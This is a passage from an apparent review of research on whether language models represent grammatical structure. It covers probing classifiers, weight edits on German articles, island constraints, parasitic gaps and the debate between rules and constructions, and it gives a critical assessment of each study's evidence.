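The overall result is also less decisive than it sounds. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between the main classifier's scores and the BLiMP scores, but with only 32 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

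A comparison within each model is stronger evidence. If the decoded structure matters, the classifier should do better on sentences from pairs the model gets right. This was clearly true for at least five models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs.

The researchers also checked single links, such as the one between subject and verb, on four difficult sets. In three of them, for most models, whether the classifier found the link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time. This figure means little without separate scores for the classifier and the model. If the classifier finds the link in half the sentences, the match rate will be 50% for any model whose answers are unrelated to the link, however accurate the model is.

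A network can contain information it does not use. Suppose it stores two numbers just before the verb, one for whether the subject is plural and one for whether the nearest noun is plural. If the later layers read only the second number, the network follows the nearest-noun shortcut, even though a classifier can decode perfectly whether the subject is plural. An intervention would reveal this, because changing the first number would have no effect on the verb, but Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions.

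These classifiers may also miss sentence structure that a model uses, because the model encodes it in a form they cannot detect or divides sentences differently from the trees that linguists draw.

### German articles

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, intervened on the models' weights instead of their activations. They studied the German words for "the", which depend on the noun's gender and case (its role in the sentence).

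| Gender | Nominative (subject) | Accusative (direct object) | Dative (indirect object) | Genitive (possessor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German singular article "der" covers three combinations of gender and case. A model that uses the intended rule works out the gender and case before choosing the article, so it produces masculine nominative "der" and feminine dative "der" under different conditions. A model that has memorised pairings of words and contexts might treat every "der" alike. Both models can choose the right article in familiar sentences.

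To separate them, Drechsel and colleagues hid an article in a sentence and calculated how each weight would have to change to make a different article more probable. They repeated this across many sentences for the same swap, such as nominative "der" to nominative "die". They then used a small network to condense the results into a single direction of change, and added a small multiple of that direction to the model's weights.

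The test is what happens in the other cells. If the model has a rule, the edit should affect only the trained cell, or spread in a way that respects gender and case. For example, an edit that turns masculine into feminine in the nominative might also turn "dem" into "der" in the dative. If the model has memorised word pairings, "die" should become more probable wherever "der" was right, even in cells grammatically unrelated to the edit.

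The table shows how many percentage points the probability of "die" rises in the model GermanBERT. Neutral text contains almost no clues to gender or case.

| Swap used to make the edit | Masculine nominative | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative "der" to feminine nominative "die" | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Feminine genitive "der" to feminine accusative "die" | 0.66 | 1.85 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
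| Feminine dative "der" to feminine accusative "die" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The second edit, which is the most informative, changes the case of feminine nouns, but it also made "die" more probable before masculine subjects, where it is never the right singular article. The changes are tiny because the researchers used only edits that kept at least 99% of the model's performance on neutral text. Across six models, some effects followed gender and case and others followed the word "der".

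The edits also changed many of the same weights. The researchers compared the 1,000 weights that each edit changed most. Among edits that swapped the same two articles, the largest overlap between any two edits averaged 75% to 90%, depending on the articles. For a control group of edits involving different articles, the figure was 38.9%.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models are not purely rule-based and rely at least partly on memorised associations. But a network that followed the rule exactly would still need a last step that turns both "masculine nominative" and "feminine dative" into the word "der". An edit to that step would affect both cells through the same weights. The small network did learn to propose no change for unrelated cells, but that training governs which sentences prompt an edit. It cannot stop an edit from affecting other sentences once it is in the weights.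 The results are therefore good evidence that the swaps share a mechanism, and weaker evidence that no rule operates before it.

The largest model, a Llama with 3.2 billion parameters, showed less spillover than the others. Drechsel and colleagues treat this only as a hint that larger models memorise less, because they tested no larger models.

### Questions that English blocks

In "I know what she smiled at", the word "what" stands for the missing object of "smiled at". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. Some phrases normally do not allow a gap inside them. The linguist John Ross named these phrases islands in 1967. One kind consists of two verb phrases joined by "and", which is why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Yet people usually accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which has the same outward form.

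Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied how models handle these cases. They took 33 joined phrases that people had rated from 1 to 7 and measured how strongly a model connects "what" with a gap. The measure uses surprisal, S(x) = −log p(x), which is higher for less expected words:

licensing = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(full stop | what) − S(full stop | that)]

If a model predicts a gap after "what", it should assign a higher surprisal to "it" and a lower surprisal to the end of the sentence than it does after "that". The surprisals below are invented.

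| Beginning of the sentence | "it" | Full stop | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 7 | 2 | (7 − 3) − (2 − 6) = 8 |
| I know that she looked down and saw | 3 | 6 | |
| I know what she drank whiskey and played | 6 | 5 | (6 − 4) − (5 − 6) = 3 |
| I know that she drank whiskey and played | 4 | 6 | |

Across 25 models, the correlation between licensing and people's ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Both the models and people therefore treated the island constraint as a matter of degree.

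The researchers then looked inside three small models, including GPT-2. They first used simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got" to find a direction a in the activations that controls whether the model expects a gap. If b is the activation in one sentence and s the activation in the other, the intervention replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

This copies the second sentence's value along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The direction came only from simple sentences, but swapping values along it also changed the models' predictions for joined verb phrases. The swap worked better for phrases with higher licensing scores. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use one mechanism for both kinds of sentence, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

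The transfer from simple sentences is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but the evidence for blocking comes partly from how blocking is measured. If a model already assigns a low probability to a gap after "what she drank whiskey and played", changing "that" to "what" along any direction can make little difference.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for the blocking itself. They learned a new direction by copying values from acceptable phrases into unacceptable ones until the models expected a gap there too. The direction also worked on phrases they had not used to learn it. The positions of all 33 phrases along this direction tracked the licensing scores, so phrases of middling acceptability tended to lie between the extremes. This graded ordering is better evidence than success on the extremes alone, because a direction that only sorted phrases into two groups would not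 produce it.

Still, the direction might track something that is only correlated with acceptability. The interventions had some effect as early as the first verb, before the model had processed the second. Acceptable phrases often begin with a verb that has no object, such as "looked down", while unacceptable ones often begin with a verb that has one, such as "drank whiskey". A simple classifier given only GloVe vectors for the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 phrases used in this experiment. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they cannot rule out such cues. Testing phrases that begin with a verb and its object but that people still accept would help show whether the direction tracks acceptability or these cues.

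They also used the direction to form a new hypothesis about English. They ran 100,000 short pieces of text from old books through GPT-2 and looked at which ones lay near each end of the direction. Near the acceptable end, "and" tended to join events in sequence, as in "crept up and stolen". Near the other end, it joined items in a list, as in "meat and bread". Perhaps "and" has slightly different meanings in the two kinds of phrase, for people as well as for GPT-2. The pattern comes from reading examples, and nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on people.

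### Whether human grammar consists of rules

A strict island rule would forbid "I know what she looked down and saw", so a model that followed it would match people less well than the models above. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue more generally that people speak by combining constructions from a vast network, so a model's failure to follow strict rules may not be a defect.

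| Rules | Constructions |
|---|---|
| few and abstract | many, from single words to whole sentence patterns |
| contain only variables | mix fixed words with open slots |
| apply regardless of context | depend on context |
| ignore frequency and similarity | respond to both |
| accept any word of the right grammatical category | restrict their slots in many ways, including by meaning |

One of their examples is "X is the new Y". People can use it to make new sentences, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense, even though its words belong to the right categories. Another is the inference from "X is more Y than Z" to "Z is less Y than X". It works for "Anne is more cheerful than Bob", but "Anne is more cheerful than careful" does not imply that careful is less cheerful than Anne.

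The objection is strong for islands and for judgements that vary with wording. It is weaker for German articles, whose table has only twelve cells and hardly any exceptions. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions behave like rules, so a model could still fail to learn one of those. The objection also does not apply to every departure from a rule. For example, BERT classifies "The doctors visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctors", which is a mistake on any account of English.

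If grammar is graded, testers should compare a model with people's judgements, item by item, instead of with a linguist's rule. Otherwise, anyone could defend any error as humanlike flexibility. The island study makes this comparison, but the study of German articles has no comparable data on how people store "der".

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that models represent hierarchical structure. Mahowald also co-wrote the island study and the objection to rules, but the positions are compatible because constructions can nest inside one another without being strict rules.

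They reject the argument that language models can only represent strings of words because they learn from strings of words. They answer that children also learn from a stream of sound but can represent more than sounds. They cite behavioural tests as evidence that models learn hierarchy, but consider classifiers and interventions more important. They also cite the question-forming networks of Ahuja and colleagues, which often learned the hierarchical rule where earlier networks had learned the linear one.

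Agarwal and colleagues' results are a reason to give the classifiers little weight in this argument, but they do not weaken the evidence from the interventions. Futrell and Mahowald also concede that models can analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do. They claim that models represent the kinds of structure linguists describe, which is a weaker claim than that a model has the correct grammar of English.

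### Exceptions to the island constraints

Sceptics have looked for failures where grammatical rules have exceptions. A phrase such as "John's talking to" is normally an island when it is the subject of a clause, so "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical. But a second gap, after "annoy", makes the sentence grammatical, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". Linguists call the gap after "talking to" parasitic. A second gap also makes joined verb phrases grammatical, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

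In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested seven models on thousands of such sentences. A model passed an item if it assigned a higher probability to "soon" than to "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 passed 40.9% of the items with parasitic gaps and 71.6% of those with joined phrases. The other six models passed at most 18.1% and 30.1% respectively.

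An alternative rule, which pairs each filler with exactly one gap, would explain this pattern. It works for ordinary questions, but in these sentences it would match "who" to the first gap, leaving no filler for the second, and so predict an object after "annoy".

However, "you" is a very common word, and a sentence with a gap after "annoy" could continue in many ways besides "soon". Lan and colleagues therefore also checked whether the preference for "soon" was stronger after "who" than in a matching sentence with "that" and no gap in the subject. Nearly all the models did better on this measure, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J had convincingly high scores. Both were trained on far more text than any person could read.

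They then retrained a Transformer on Wikipedia with 200 extra sentences of these types, built differently from the test sentences.

| Test | Wikipedia only | With extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap, "soon" more probable | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gap, stronger preference after "who" | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Joined phrases, "soon" more probable | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Joined phrases, stronger preference after "who" | 56.7% | 97.2% |

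The network could evidently learn much more than it had learned from ordinary text. Lan and colleagues take this as tentative support for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since children seem to learn these exceptions without extra examples. The result comes from a single training run, and the researchers acknowledge that a better learner might find indirect evidence that this network missed.

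In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) later tested eight models on the same exceptions and on a third pattern. English allows "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" On all three patterns, every model except Llama 3.2 3B preferred the ungrammatical version in most cases. The study used only the direct comparison of two words, so the doubts about "you" and "soon" apply to it too. Ziv and colleagues also note that newer versions of ChatGPT seem to handle the third pattern, perhaps because their training text includes linguists' papers about it. So the failures are well established for small and older models, but they are little evidence about the largest current ones.

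Ziv and colleagues also make a more general argument, drawn from a 2024 paper by Danny Fox and Roni Katzir. People can recognise that a sentence is correct but unlikely, or likely but wrong. For example, people often say things like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and can then recognise the mistake. A language model supplies only probabilities, and nothing in its design suggests a separate notion of correctness. Hu and colleagues' account of minimal pairs answers part of this argument, because comparing two sentences with the same message can still reveal grammatical knowledge. Whether a model also represents correctness separately is a question about its internal states, and Ziv and colleagues accept that work on those states might one day find such a representation.

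Interventions could also test the one-gap rule. If a model follows it, the signal that Boguraev and Mahowald found for an expected gap should fade after "talking to" and stay weak at "annoy". Restoring the signal at "annoy" should make "soon" more probable.
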